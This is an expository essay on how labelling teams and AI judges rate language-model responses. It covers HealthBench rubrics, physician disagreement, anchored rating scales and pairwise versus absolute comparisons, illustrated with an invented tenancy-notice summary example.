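HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a collection of conversations about health, each with its own rubric. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a response should avoid. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a response to an emergency physician's question should not recommend the drug vasopressin in place of epinephrine.

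An AI judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring:

score = points for all criteria met, including negative points / total of the positive points available

A response that does enough harm can score below zero. The model's overall score is the average across conversations, or 0 if that average is negative. Every conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has.

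The rubrics are still in use, sometimes for new purposes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, against 41,180 HealthBench criteria, about three in ten of which described content to avoid. The researchers also repeated the analysis without the criteria about seeking medical care. This was sensible because the physicians had written them for a chatbot, and a search summary may not have the same duties. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. Long responses can influence automated graders, so *InclusionMed* (2026) reports its score with an adjustment for length, in an attempt to remove this source of contamination after scoring.

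In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined how far physicians agree when they apply the criteria themselves. They used 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because physicians judged criteria met 77% of the time, they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, so kappa is only about .36.

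Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being harsher or more lenient than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from particular combinations of physician, response and criterion, or from inconsistency within one physician. These two sources can't be separated because no physician judged the same case twice.

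Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, against 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, practically the same as with no uncertainty. Apparently physicians can agree on how a response should handle an open medical question, but have more trouble when they don't know the patient's situation. The effect explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing information would not make physicians agree on everything. Still, a labelling team can easily check for it. If the tenant's prompt left out the page with the date on it, raters would have to guess whether a good response should have asked for it.

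These figures cover only 34 general criteria that physicians agreed to use across many conversations, and an AI classified most of them as requiring an opinion about what a response ought to do. Criteria written for one conversation may be easier to apply. *ExecRubrics* (2026) also notes that an item such as "does not overstate certainty" leaves someone to decide how much certainty is too much.

### A rubric for the tenancy notice

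The following rubric uses HealthBench's scoring method. Both responses state that the tenancy is ending, but only A has the right date.

| Item | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 30 April as the moving-out date | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| States that the landlord is ending the tenancy | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Suggests a useful next step | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| Acknowledges that moving may be stressful | +2 | 0 | 2 |
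| Gives a wrong moving-out date | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Total | | 16 | 4 |
| Score (total divided by 22) | | .73 | .18 |

The first and last items together distinguish a missing date from a wrong one. A response with no date scores zero on both, while one with the wrong date loses 8 points because the tenant may rely on it and still be in the flat on 1 May.

Most of A's lead comes from the weights. If every item counted for one point, each response would score 2 out of 4. Without the item about wrong dates, B would win by 3 points to 2. The remaining items would all be correct and relevant, and a team could apply them with perfect agreement, but the team would give the higher score to the summary that might cost somebody their deposit.

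B could also win with the original weights if the rubric were longer. Three more items worth 4 points each, all describing useful parts of B's checklist, would tie the responses at 16 points out of 34, and a fourth would put B ahead. Points for small merits can add up to more than the penalty for a serious error. *ClinConsensus* uses a threshold partly for this reason. A non-negotiable criterion like those of Loye and colleagues would have a similar effect, because the wrong date would cap B's score however much useful packing advice it gave.

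Someone also has to justify including the third and fourth items. The tenant asked for a summary, so advice and sympathy might count as contamination. But housing advisers might report that tenants who get a correct summary and no next step often do nothing. The team can answer this factual question better from incidents than from its own opinion of what a summary should be.

### Rubrics that mislead people

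Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a language model could write all the rubrics. They used 1,147 pairs of responses, chosen because they were hard to judge. In many pairs, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The researchers recorded how often a judge picked the response that people had originally preferred.

In one part of the study, two people with experience of evaluating language models each judged 100 of these pairs, using human-written rubrics in one condition and rubrics written by Google's Gemini in the other. Gemini also judged the same pairs with the same rubrics.

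| Judge | Human-written rubrics | Gemini-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Guessing would give about 50%. Experienced people with a poor rubric did much worse than a model with a good one, so the poor rubrics evidently misled human raters as well. Two people is a very small sample, though. The study also didn't have people judge without a rubric, so it can't show whether Gemini's rubrics were worse for them than no rubric. For AI judges, Gemini's rubrics were usually slightly better than none. For example, Gemini 3 Flash scored 56.4% without a rubric, 58.0% with its own and 85.3% with a human-written one.

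Model-written rubrics had both of the faults that psychologists look for in a criterion, deficiency (leaving out things that matter) and contamination (including things that don't). Five rubric-writing methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the items that people had written, and 54% to 76% of the items they produced matched nothing on the human list. The second range overstates the contamination, because the matching was strict and a short human list leaves out many reasonable items. An AI judge that rated how necessary each item was put 17.9% of model-written items in the lowest category, "irrelevant", compared with 10.1% of human-written ones.

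One prompt in the study was a question about the savings on 120,000 over 30 years that didn't include an interest rate. Under the human-written rubric, responses earned credit for noticing this and asking for the rate. The model-written rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% and calculated an answer scored higher than one that asked. The gap between the two kinds of rubric was widest on safety, where model-written rubrics tended to list everything the user had requested and omit the requirement to refuse. One AI judge scored 25.3% with model-written rubrics and 91.3% with human-written ones.

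Generating more model-written rubrics hardly changed Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy, but it reached 75.4% with two human-written items picked at random and 85.3% with eight. A labelling team short of expert time should probably use it to find the two or three items that matter most. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, also reports that model-written rubrics have done worse than expert ones in comparisons so far. It leaves open whether an expert could close the gap by correcting them cheaply.

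### Agreement gained by measuring less

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) makes the usual argument for rubrics, which is that a single overall score hides its reasons and lets length or polish affect the result. Some of the gains in agreement from using rubrics are large. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an automated evaluator of personal health assistants used either general principles or detailed yes-or-no items. Its intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement suited to scores from several raters) with a panel of six experts was .291 with the principles and .876 with the items.

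But a rubric can also raise agreement by giving raters less to judge. If raters of the tenancy summaries only had to check whether a date appeared, they would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would carry very little information. The attenuation formula from the first section shows how this could make labels worse. Suppose that overall ratings have a reliability of .40, and that without random error they would correlate .80 with what the developer wants. Their actual correlation is .80 × √.40, or about .51. Now suppose a rubric doubles the reliability to .80 but measures a narrower quality that would correlate only .50 without random error. The actual correlation falls to .50 × √.80, or about .45, so the labels are less useful even though they are more reliable.

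*Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about when more detailed instructions help. The researchers started with existing human ratings and the codebooks, which are written instructions and scoring guides for rating tasks. A reasoning model rated each item up to 16 times, and the researchers saved a line of reasoning that reached the same rating as the human. Another model then turned the saved reasoning into step-by-step instructions and fuller descriptions of each score. Four AI judges from different companies rated new items using the old and the new codebooks.

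Average agreement among the four judges, measured by intraclass correlation, rose from .580 to .621 across eight rating tasks. Agreement rose on the correctness of chatbot responses (.578 to .649) and the complexity of short stories (.613 to .700), but fell on how engaging the stories were (.883 to .810). A second version of the codebooks, made with a different reasoning model, led to a similar fall, to .823.

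With the new codebooks, the judges' rank correlation with human ratings of engagement rose from .303 to .380 for one version and .391 for the other. Zhang, Gao and colleagues suggest that the old codebook had given the judges a shared bias, which made them agree with each other. The result fits that explanation, though only one of the two increases was statistically significant. The researchers didn't test the codebooks on human raters, who might skip long instructions that a model would read in full.

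Experts may also disagree even with a detailed rubric. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts scored business ideas on six dimensions with a written description of each score, and still applied different assumptions and thresholds. So a rubric doesn't always remove the judgement its critics want to protect, but it does limit what raters can apply that judgement to. *JudgmentBench*, which compared rubrics with preferences for legal work, suggests that experienced lawyers recognise persuasive force and strategic judgement but find them hard to list in advance, so a rubric written beforehand could miss them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues accept a similar limit for creative writing.

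One reply is to collect an overall judgement alongside the rubric. This needn't take long. In *JudgmentBench*, choosing between two pieces of legal work took about 40% of the time needed for the rubric. The overall judgement can also help the team look for deficiency in the rubric. If raters fill in the tenancy rubric, give A .73 and B .18, and still prefer B overall, something other than the five items is affecting them. They may have noticed something valuable in B that the rubric left out, or they may just prefer answers with headings. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend treating genuine preferences differently from faults in the measuring instrument, but a preference for B with no reason given could be either.

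The overall judgement isn't enough to settle this, and adding it to the score would bring back whatever the rubric was meant to exclude. *SoK* lists combinations of rubrics with an overall or pairwise judgement as something researchers still need to test. Until they do, it is safer to record the rubric score and the overall judgement separately and have someone who knows the subject read the pairs on which they conflict. If that person finds that B's checklist warned the tenant to photograph the flat before leaving, and that tenants without photographs often lose their deposits, the team has a new critical incident and a reason to add a sixth item to the rubric.

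## Rating scales with described points

Every item in the tenancy rubric is a yes-or-no question, but many qualities vary by degree. If a team asks raters to score accuracy from 1 to 5 without defining the numbers, one rater may give a 3 to any summary with a mistake while another gives a 3 to summaries that are nearly perfect. An anchored rating scale defines each score with a description or example, which psychologists call an anchor, and the rater picks the score whose anchor is the closest match.

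The idea is sensible, which makes it easy to overestimate the evidence for it. Campion and colleagues, who listed the components of interview structure in 1997, attributed the popularity of anchored scales more to logical appeal than to strong research, as Levashina and colleagues note. Interview studies since then have mostly found that anchors help, but research on performance appraisal has found much less benefit.

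### Smith and Kendall's method

Early appraisal forms named a trait, such as integrity, above a line marked with numbers or adjectives. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) describes decades of studies in which supervisors using these forms disagreed with each other, scored too generously and gave everyone similar scores. Many researchers blamed the forms' lack of guidance.

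In 1963, Smith and Kendall published an alternative they had developed for rating nurses. Like the job analysis in the previous section, it starts from critical incidents. One group of experts names the qualities to be rated and writes incidents that show good, average and poor examples of each. The researchers shuffle the incidents and give them to a second group, who decide which quality each one illustrates. The researchers drop any incident that the second group sorts inconsistently. This is like checking a translation by having someone else translate it back. Experts then place each remaining incident on the scale, and the researchers drop any whose position the experts can't agree on and use the rest as anchors.

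Suppose ten housing advisers sort and score some incidents involving summaries of the landlord's notice. The spread is the standard deviation of their scores.

| What the summary did | Advisers who sorted it under accuracy | Average score | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave 30 April and said the tenancy was ending | 10 | 4.8 | 0.4 | Keep |
| Gave the date as "around the end of April" | 9 | 3.1 | 0.5 | Keep |
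| Left out the date | 9 | 2.6 | 1.5 | Drop |
| Told the tenant not to worry | 4 | – | – | Drop |
| Gave 31 May | 10 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Keep |

Losing the fourth incident matters little, since it probably belongs under tone. Losing the third matters more because models will often leave out dates, and raters will need to know what score to give. Discarding incidents that experts disagree about produces clear anchors but may leave raters without help on the hardest cases. It would be better to ask the advisers why they disagreed. Perhaps some assumed that the tenant would check the notice and others that the tenant would read only the summary. Once the team tells them to assume that the tenant reads only the summary, they might all score the omission at about 2.

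The method also takes a lot of work. When John Flanagan and colleagues studied military officers, they collected more than 3,000 incidents.

### Evidence from interviews

The most useful figures come from *Asking applicants what they would do versus what they did do* (Taylor and Small, 2002), a meta-analysis of structured interviews. Levashina and colleagues report its results for 19 studies of questions about past behaviour, in which interviews with anchored scales had a validity of .35 and a reliability of .77, compared with .26 and .73 for interviews without them. By the formula used earlier for pairs of employees, the better performer would have the higher interview score about 61% of the time with anchored scales and about 58% without them.

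Better agreement between interviewers explains very little of this difference. According to the attenuation formula, raising reliability from .73 to .77 would raise a validity of .26 only to .26 × √(.77/.73), or about .27. Levashina and colleagues suggest that anchors may also make ratings more relevant to the job, because their authors base them on things that employees do or need to do. But Taylor and Small were comparing different studies, and an employer who takes the trouble to write anchors has probably taken trouble over the questions too. Some of the remaining .08 may therefore have nothing to do with the anchors. (Taylor and Small also give a much higher figure of .63, but they compare it with .47 for questions about hypothetical situations. Both sets of interviews used anchored scales.)

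Two other studies that Levashina and colleagues review looked at anchors more directly. Maurer (2002) found that anchored scales improved agreement and accuracy, and that job experts using them gave no better ratings than people without that expertise. This is encouraging for a labelling team that can't afford many experts, but the result probably wouldn't extend to every kind of anchor. A labeller can easily check a summary against "gives the date in the notice", but "makes no mistakes about housing law" is little use to someone who doesn't know the law.

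Reilly and colleagues (2006) found that anchors reduced how much bias against applicants with disabilities affected ratings, and that a five-point scale with an anchor at every point did so more than one with anchors only at the two ends. Levashina and colleagues think that anchoring every point should also improve reliability and validity, since gaps between anchors leave more to the rater's discretion. They present this as a proposition for researchers to test, and note that applicants' answers often fall between two anchors anyway. Adding more points is unlikely to help. The National Research Council reviewed research in which scales with more than five points were no more reliable, and reliability dropped with fewer than three points or more than nine.

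### Evidence from performance appraisal

In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (Borman and Dunnette, 1975), 23 US Navy officers rated their subordinates using three kinds of scale. One had behavioural anchors, another had the same qualities and definitions but no anchors, and the third used personality traits. The researchers measured leniency, agreement between raters, how well the ratings distinguished between subordinates, and the halo effect, in which one strong impression affects the scores on every quality. The anchored scales did somewhat better on three of the four measures, but the choice of scale never explained more than 5% of the variance.

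*An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* used a similar design, with 30 graduate students rating three professors who had taught them. Ratings were too lenient and showed some halo effect on every scale. Some evidence suggested that ratings were less lenient, and differed more clearly between professors, when the scales covered qualities derived by Smith and Kendall's method, whether or not those scales had anchors. The method may have helped mainly by identifying what to rate.

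Some comparisons found no advantage for anchored scales. Among 74 technicians in the United States and 145 in Australia and New Zealand, anchored scales were no better than global scales, which ask for broad judgements, on any property the researchers examined. The global scales had slightly higher validity.

In 1980, Frank Landy and James Farr reviewed hundreds of articles on performance rating from the previous 30 years. They found no clear evidence that any format was better than the others, and called for a moratorium on research into formats so that psychologists could study how raters notice, remember and judge what people do. *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating Processes* (Cambon and Steiner, 2015) reports that researchers largely observed the moratorium for the next 30 years. Landy declared it over in 2009.

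These results don't prove that anchors are useless. One weakness, which the National Research Council points out, is that researchers often built the unanchored scale from the same job analysis as the anchored one. The studies are therefore a fair test of whether to print anchors on the form, but they can't show whether Smith and Kendall's whole method is worth the effort. The Council also concludes that format matters very little as long as the qualities and anchors are clearly defined, which doesn't support leaving the points of a scale undefined.

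The other reason is that many of the studies measured leniency and halo without having correct ratings to compare against. An employee who is good at everything should get high scores for everything, and a scale that spreads those scores out may be less accurate. This objection doesn't apply to the finding about validity among the technicians, so that finding is some of the stronger evidence against anchors.

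The best format may also depend on the purpose. Cambon and Steiner had participants watch videos of seven people and rate them. Some rating items described a person's own behaviour, such as always admitting mistakes. Others described how people treat that person, such as going to them for an objective opinion. The items about how people treat the person were better for telling people apart, while those about the person's own behaviour were better for separating each person's strengths and weaknesses. Neither set was an anchored scale in Smith and Kendall's sense. Still, a labelling team that wants to know which response is best may need different wording from one that wants to know what is wrong with each.

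### Why interviews give better results

Memory is probably part of the explanation. An interviewer scores an answer soon after hearing it, but a supervisor may have to recall a whole year's work. The National Research Council cites evidence that supervisors think about employees in terms of broad traits, such as initiative and maturity. When they have to rate specific behaviour, they may work backwards from a general impression, and a carefully written anchor won't help them remember what they have forgotten. In a 1978 experiment by Borman, raters watched recorded performances and used carefully designed scales. Their ratings correlated with experts' ratings at .69 for managers and .64 for recruiters, which Borman considered higher than is usual in workplaces.

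Interview anchors also cover less than appraisal anchors, because they can describe good and bad answers to one question that every applicant will hear. Appraisal anchors have to represent a year of varied work, and a supervisor may never have seen an employee do anything like the example in an anchor.

The two sets of results may also differ less than they appear to. Borman and Dunnette kept the qualities and definitions the same and changed only the anchors, whereas Taylor and Small compared interviews that could differ in many other ways.

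Labellers have the response in front of them, so memory should be less of a problem than for supervisors. But a general-purpose labelling project that uses one scale for thousands of different prompts needs anchors as broad as those on an appraisal form.

### Anchors for model responses

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used broad anchors of this kind. About 200 people scored 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with a written description for every score. For correctness, a 4 meant the response was completely accurate with nothing necessary missing, a 2 meant it mixed correct and incorrect information, and a 0 meant it was completely incorrect. The guidelines also included five prompts with scored example responses.

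One of the examples shows why raters need examples as well as descriptions. The prompt asked for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response only copied the passage's first sentence. The sentence was true, but the response scored 1 for correctness because Wang and colleagues defined correctness to include doing what the prompt asked.

This definition may have made two of the scales difficult to separate. Correctness had a correlation of .85 with helpfulness, so it accounts for about 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness scores. Adding the other three qualities raised this only to 73.0%. Correctness may be most of what makes a response helpful, but raters may also have used one impression for both scores, or the two sets of anchors may have described much the same thing. A developer who paid for five scores per response would want to know which explanation is true,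 because two of those scores may measure the same thing.

Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, used anchors with examples to rate surgeons instead of models. They analysed 4,210 remarks that senior surgeons made to trainees during operations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, proposed six qualities to rate, including clarity, urgency and timeliness, and then scored every remark from 1 to 5. The scales had descriptions and examples at 1, 3 and 5. An example at 5 for actionability was an instruction to angle an instrument down by 30 degrees.

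The researchers revised the anchors after a practice round. Two people with surgical knowledge scored 30 remarks without seeing the model's scores, and discussed any where their scores differed by two points or more. If both had independently given the same score and the model had given a different one, the researchers added the remark to the scale as a new example, up to two for each anchor.

On a new set of 30 remarks, the raters' agreement with each other, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from .44 for timeliness to .79 for encouragement. The model's agreement with their average scores ranged from .54 to .79. This kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. With only 30 remarks, the estimates are imprecise. For example, the model's agreement with people on clarity was .75, with a 95% confidence interval of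 .49 to .92.

The low figure for timeliness may come mostly from what raters were shown, rather than from how well the anchors were written. The top score required immediate feedback during the action, but raters saw only a line of transcript, with no video or timings, so they had to guess when the surgeon had spoken. Even so, when GPT-4o scored the six qualities, timeliness had the strongest positive association with trainees changing what they were doing.

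Two other models used the finished scales and agreed with GPT-4o only moderately, with average kappas of .53 and .60. For encouragement, one model's kappa was only .25. So AI judges can apply a scale differently even with the same anchors and examples, and a team that changes its judge needs to check the new one against human ratings again.

Kocielnik and colleagues didn't measure agreement before adding the new examples, and neither they nor Wang and colleagues had anyone score the same items without anchors. The codebook experiment by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, described in the previous section, is closer to a test of anchors, but it compared more guidance with less, and changed the instructions as well as the descriptions of each score. A labelling team could copy Borman and Dunnette's design quite cheaply by giving all its raters the same definitions, showing anchors to half of them,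 and including some responses with known errors to see which group scored those more accurately.

### An accuracy scale for the tenancy notice

Each point on the following scale has a description and an example. The scale applies only to summaries of this notice, on the assumption that the tenant may rely on the summary alone.

| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Everything the tenant needs to act on is correct | Says the tenancy is ending and gives 30 April |
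| 4 | Contains a slip that wouldn't change what the tenant does | Gets the letting agent's name wrong |
| 3 | Correct but too vague to plan around | Says "around the end of April" |
| 2 | Leaves out something the tenant needs in order to act | Gives no date |
| 1 | Would lead the tenant to miss the deadline | Gives 31 May |

Response A scores 5 and response B scores 1. On HelpSteer's correctness scale, B might well get a 2 out of 4, because one wrong date in a screenful of otherwise accurate advice is "a mix of correct and incorrect information". The tenancy scale gives B the lowest score because the scale's author knew which mistake would cause harm. HelpSteer had more than 10,000 prompts, so writing a separate scale for each would have been impractical. A reasonable compromise would be to write one scale for each common type of request, such as summaries of letters that contain a deadline.

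If raters seem to choose a score first and then find an anchor to justify it, the team can hide the scale. The National Research Council describes a method from 1972 in which raters see descriptions of good, average and poor performance in random order. For each one, they decide whether the employee is better, worse or about the same, and someone else calculates the score. A labelling team could use the same method to catch careless raters, since nobody should rate a summary better than the good example but worse than the average one.

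Suppose the model produces response C. It says that the landlord is ending the tenancy and wants the tenant out by 30 April. It adds that the tenant doesn't have to leave by then, because the law requires two months' notice and the landlord gave only five weeks. The scale's writers didn't anticipate this kind of response. One rater sees the correct date and gives C a 5. Another sees that C says the tenant may stay past the deadline and gives it a 1. Their average is 3, the score for a vague date, although C isn't vague.

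If the law in this invented example requires two months, C is the most valuable of the three responses, and A's score of 5 looks too high because A repeated an invalid demand as if it were settled. But if the law requires only one month, C may be worse than B, since a tenant who sees that C has the date right is likely to trust the rest. The examples in the table don't help because they only cover what the notice says. The description for a score of 1 does cover C, but only for a rater who knows the law.

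The team could split accuracy into two scales, one for whether the response reports the notice correctly and one for whether it is right about the tenant's position. C would score 5 on the first. An expert should rate the second, or other raters should at least have a "can't judge" option. The team should also ask raters to flag any response that fits no anchor, or fits two. Kocielnik and colleagues' rule for adding examples wouldn't add C, because it applies only when both raters give the same score. Their raters would have discussed a gap of four points, but two labellers who don't know the notice period could easily settle on a 3. A housing adviser could look the period up.

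## Comparing two responses or scoring each alone

Anchors reduce the differences between raters who use the same scale. A labelling team can also drop the scale and ask raters which of two responses is better. This is a pairwise comparison, the simplest relative format. In relative formats, raters judge items against each other, while in absolute formats they score each item on its own. Preference labels usually come from comparisons, but research on employee appraisal has dealt almost entirely with absolute ratings.

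### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

The theory of comparison is about a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered judges who look at two samples of handwriting and pick the better one. A judge who sees the same pair again may choose differently, because how good each sample seems varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone used this inconsistency as a measuring tool. If judges choose the first sample 99% of the time, the two must be far apart in quality, and if they choose it 55% of the time, the two must be close. The full law is

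*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x* × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂)

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the usual perceived quality of the two samples, σ₁ and σ₂ are how much those perceptions fluctuate, and *r* is the correlation between the fluctuations. The judges' choices determine *x*, which is 0 if they pick each sample half the time, 0.67 if they pick the first 75% of the time, and 1.28 if they pick it 90% of the time. In the simplest case, both fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated, so the distance between the samples is 1.41*x*, and a 75% majority puts them about 0.95 apart. The Bradley-Terry model behind most reward models also converts choice rates into distances, but with a slightly different curve.

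Comparison removes differences in severity because a judge's perceptions of the two responses tend to fluctuate together, as measured by the correlation *r*. Thurstone pointed out that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both samples, so the mood has little effect on which one wins. Suppose two responses are one unit apart and the perceived quality of each fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1. If the fluctuations are unrelated, the better response wins 76% of the time. If they correlate at .5, with the same standard deviations, it wins 84% of the time.

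Lasting differences between raters cancel in the same way. Suppose a lenient rater would give two summaries 5 and 4, and a severe rater would give them 3 and 2. If the severe rater scores only the better summary and the lenient rater scores only the worse one, the worse one gets the higher score, 4 to 3. If either rater compares both summaries, that rater will prefer the better one.

Comparing two responses removes differences in severity between raters, so its benefit depends on how large those differences are. HealthBench's physicians differed very little in severity, so comparison would have had little to remove.

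Thurstone also saw that contrast complicates comparisons, because an unusually fine sample makes its neighbour look worse than it would alone. He expected this to matter less for complex things like handwriting than for weights or shades of grey. He also noted that applying the law to a group assumes the group isn't split by prejudices for or against particular features. Labellers who either love or hate headings would break that assumption.

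### What a comparison leaves out

The zero point of Thurstone's scale is arbitrary. The researcher assigns zero to one sample and measures the others from it, so the scale shows how far apart the samples are in quality but not how good any of them is. Similarly, comparing two bad responses identifies the better one without showing that both are bad.

Suppose a model writes response D, which tells the tenant that the landlord's notice is a routine reminder and needs no reply. Raters who compare D with response B, the long summary with the wrong date, will choose B because it at least says that the tenancy is ending. This win is recorded in the same way as a win by a good response. But on the accuracy scale in the previous section, B and D would both score 1. Similarly, if an update made all of a model's responses worse by the same amount, the results of comparisons among them would not change.

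A team can recover some of this information by including a response of known quality, such as a summary that a housing adviser has approved. A response that raters regularly prefer to the approved summary is probably good enough to use.

Comparisons also require more judgements. Each rater makes 50 judgements to score 50 responses, but 1,225 to compare every pair. The comparisons may not produce a ranking, because a rater can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

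### Relative formats in appraisal

Goffin and Olson (2011) reviewed research that used both comparative and absolute ratings to measure job performance, attitudes and personality traits. They found that comparative ratings were more valid, and suggested that people may have evolved to judge others by comparison. One comparative format is the relative percentile method, in which a supervisor rates each employee from 0 to 100, with 50 as the average for the job. In a study of 170 managers at an assessment centre, these ratings combined with conventional absolute ones predicted the centre's own measures of the managers better than the absolute ratings alone.

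This seems to conflict with Landy and Farr's 1980 conclusion that no rating format was clearly better than the others. But *Working With Social Comparisons in the Appraisal and Management of Performance* (2016) cites an estimate that less than 4% of published research on performance ratings involved relative formats, so most research on formats has probably compared one absolute scale with another.

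A clear strength of the appraisal evidence is that it checks ratings against a separate criterion. It transfers less well to labelling in one respect, because a supervisor can compare an employee with dozens of people they have watched at work, while a labeller usually has only the other response on the screen.

### People who used both formats

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, were among the first to compare the formats on model responses. They collected human scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses and human comparisons of the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. For each of 500 pairs, they then checked whether the response with the higher score had also won the comparison.

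| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in the scores only | 27.5% |
| Tie in the comparison only | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

People's comparisons and individual scores conflicted on about 59% of pairs. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, used as an AI judge, the two formats conflicted on 58% of a much larger set. Most of these conflicts involved a tie in one format. But when both formats gave a winner, people picked opposite winners about a third of the time (14.2% of all pairs, out of 41.5%).

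Much of this disagreement between the two formats may be ordinary unreliability. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one person's comparisons matched the majority view of three others, giving half a mark if only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the match between the two formats by the same rule gives 63.1%, so by this rough measure, changing the format made no more difference than changing the person. The pairs on which the formats conflicted were also closer in quality than the others.

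The format mattered more clearly in evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained one. That 0.7-point difference is tiny, but a developer who trains and tests in the same format may overestimate its progress.

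Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts on Chinese painting use both formats, with five experts for each of three categories of painting. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared 612 pairs of those paintings on each quality. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured the experts' agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when the rankings are identical. *W* averaged .795 for comparisons and .697 for scores, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

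Each expert made about 12 comparisons for every score, which would favour comparison, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparison kept its advantage when they equalised the number of judgements. The advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities. The experts had also agreed through discussion which paintings belonged in high, medium and low groups, and comparisons reproduced these groups more accurately than scores did (92% against 86%).

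The scores were still useful for placing the comparison results on the 1-to-5 scale. Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as fixed points. Their two methods of converting comparisons into scores gave results that differed by an average of 0.16 points with the fixed points and 0.28 without them. The experiment is good evidence that experts can rank more consistently by comparing, but they were judging paintings, which have no equivalent of a wrong moving-out date.

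Comparison can also make human judgements noisier. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) studied whether a model's reply was a reasonable way to continue a conversation. In a pilot, their raters struggled to say consistently which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. They concluded that people tend to see a reply as either making sense or not, and switched to a yes-or-no question. They don't report figures for the pilot, but the explanation is plausible. For example, if two summaries both correctly give the date as 30 April, asking which is more correct about the date invites raters to look for some other difference.

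### Reliability and distraction in AI judges

AI judges also seem to agree more when they compare. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied how well AI judges can tell which of several models is better overall. Judges may favour different models. For example, one judge may like a terse model that another dislikes, and giving both judges more prompts won't remove that difference. With a single judge and unlimited prompts, reliability can therefore rise only to

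ceiling = variance between models / (variance between models + variance from judges favouring different models)

In the comparison test, four AI judges compared responses from 12 models with those of one fixed model on 24 prompts. The two variances were .0801 and .0011, which gives a ceiling of .986. When six current AI judges scored responses from 0 to 5 instead, the ceiling ranged from .798 to .929 across four sets of prompts. On the set with the lowest ceiling, a single judge could never reach a reliability of .80, and reaching it with 30 prompts would take five judges.

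The gap may be smaller than it appears from these figures. Anand dropped incomplete data, which left only 11 models for the comparison estimate. Its interval runs from .934 to 1.000, and the lower end is barely above the best result for scoring.

Better instructions also made the scores much more reliable. On one set of questions, Anand replaced a general 0-to-5 rubric with the benchmark's own instructions, a 1-to-10 scale, and model answers for subjects such as maths. The number of AI judges needed for a reliability of .80 fell from 18 to 3. A team whose AI scores are unreliable should therefore check its instructions before adding judges.

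Judges can agree and still be wrong. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features could mislead four AI judges built from freely available models. After each judge chose between two responses, another model rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. The judges then favored the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they compared the two directly, but in only 9% when they scored each separately.

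Separate scores often produced ties, but they could still register differences in quality. When Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges pairs in which both responses followed all the formatting instructions, separate scores produced a tie 85% to 93% of the time, while comparisons did so only 2% to 7% of the time. When one response broke some of the instructions, the two largest judges could usually identify the better response with either method. After the researchers made the worse response more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons and held steady for scores. Scoring therefore protected these judges from distraction while still letting them detect errors, at least when a program could verify the errors.

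Tripathi and colleagues had no human raters. Their judges are also older and weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect may well have changed. Their result still fits with Anand's, because judges that share a bias toward confident prose will agree on which model is better. Comparison can therefore make them more reliable but less valid.

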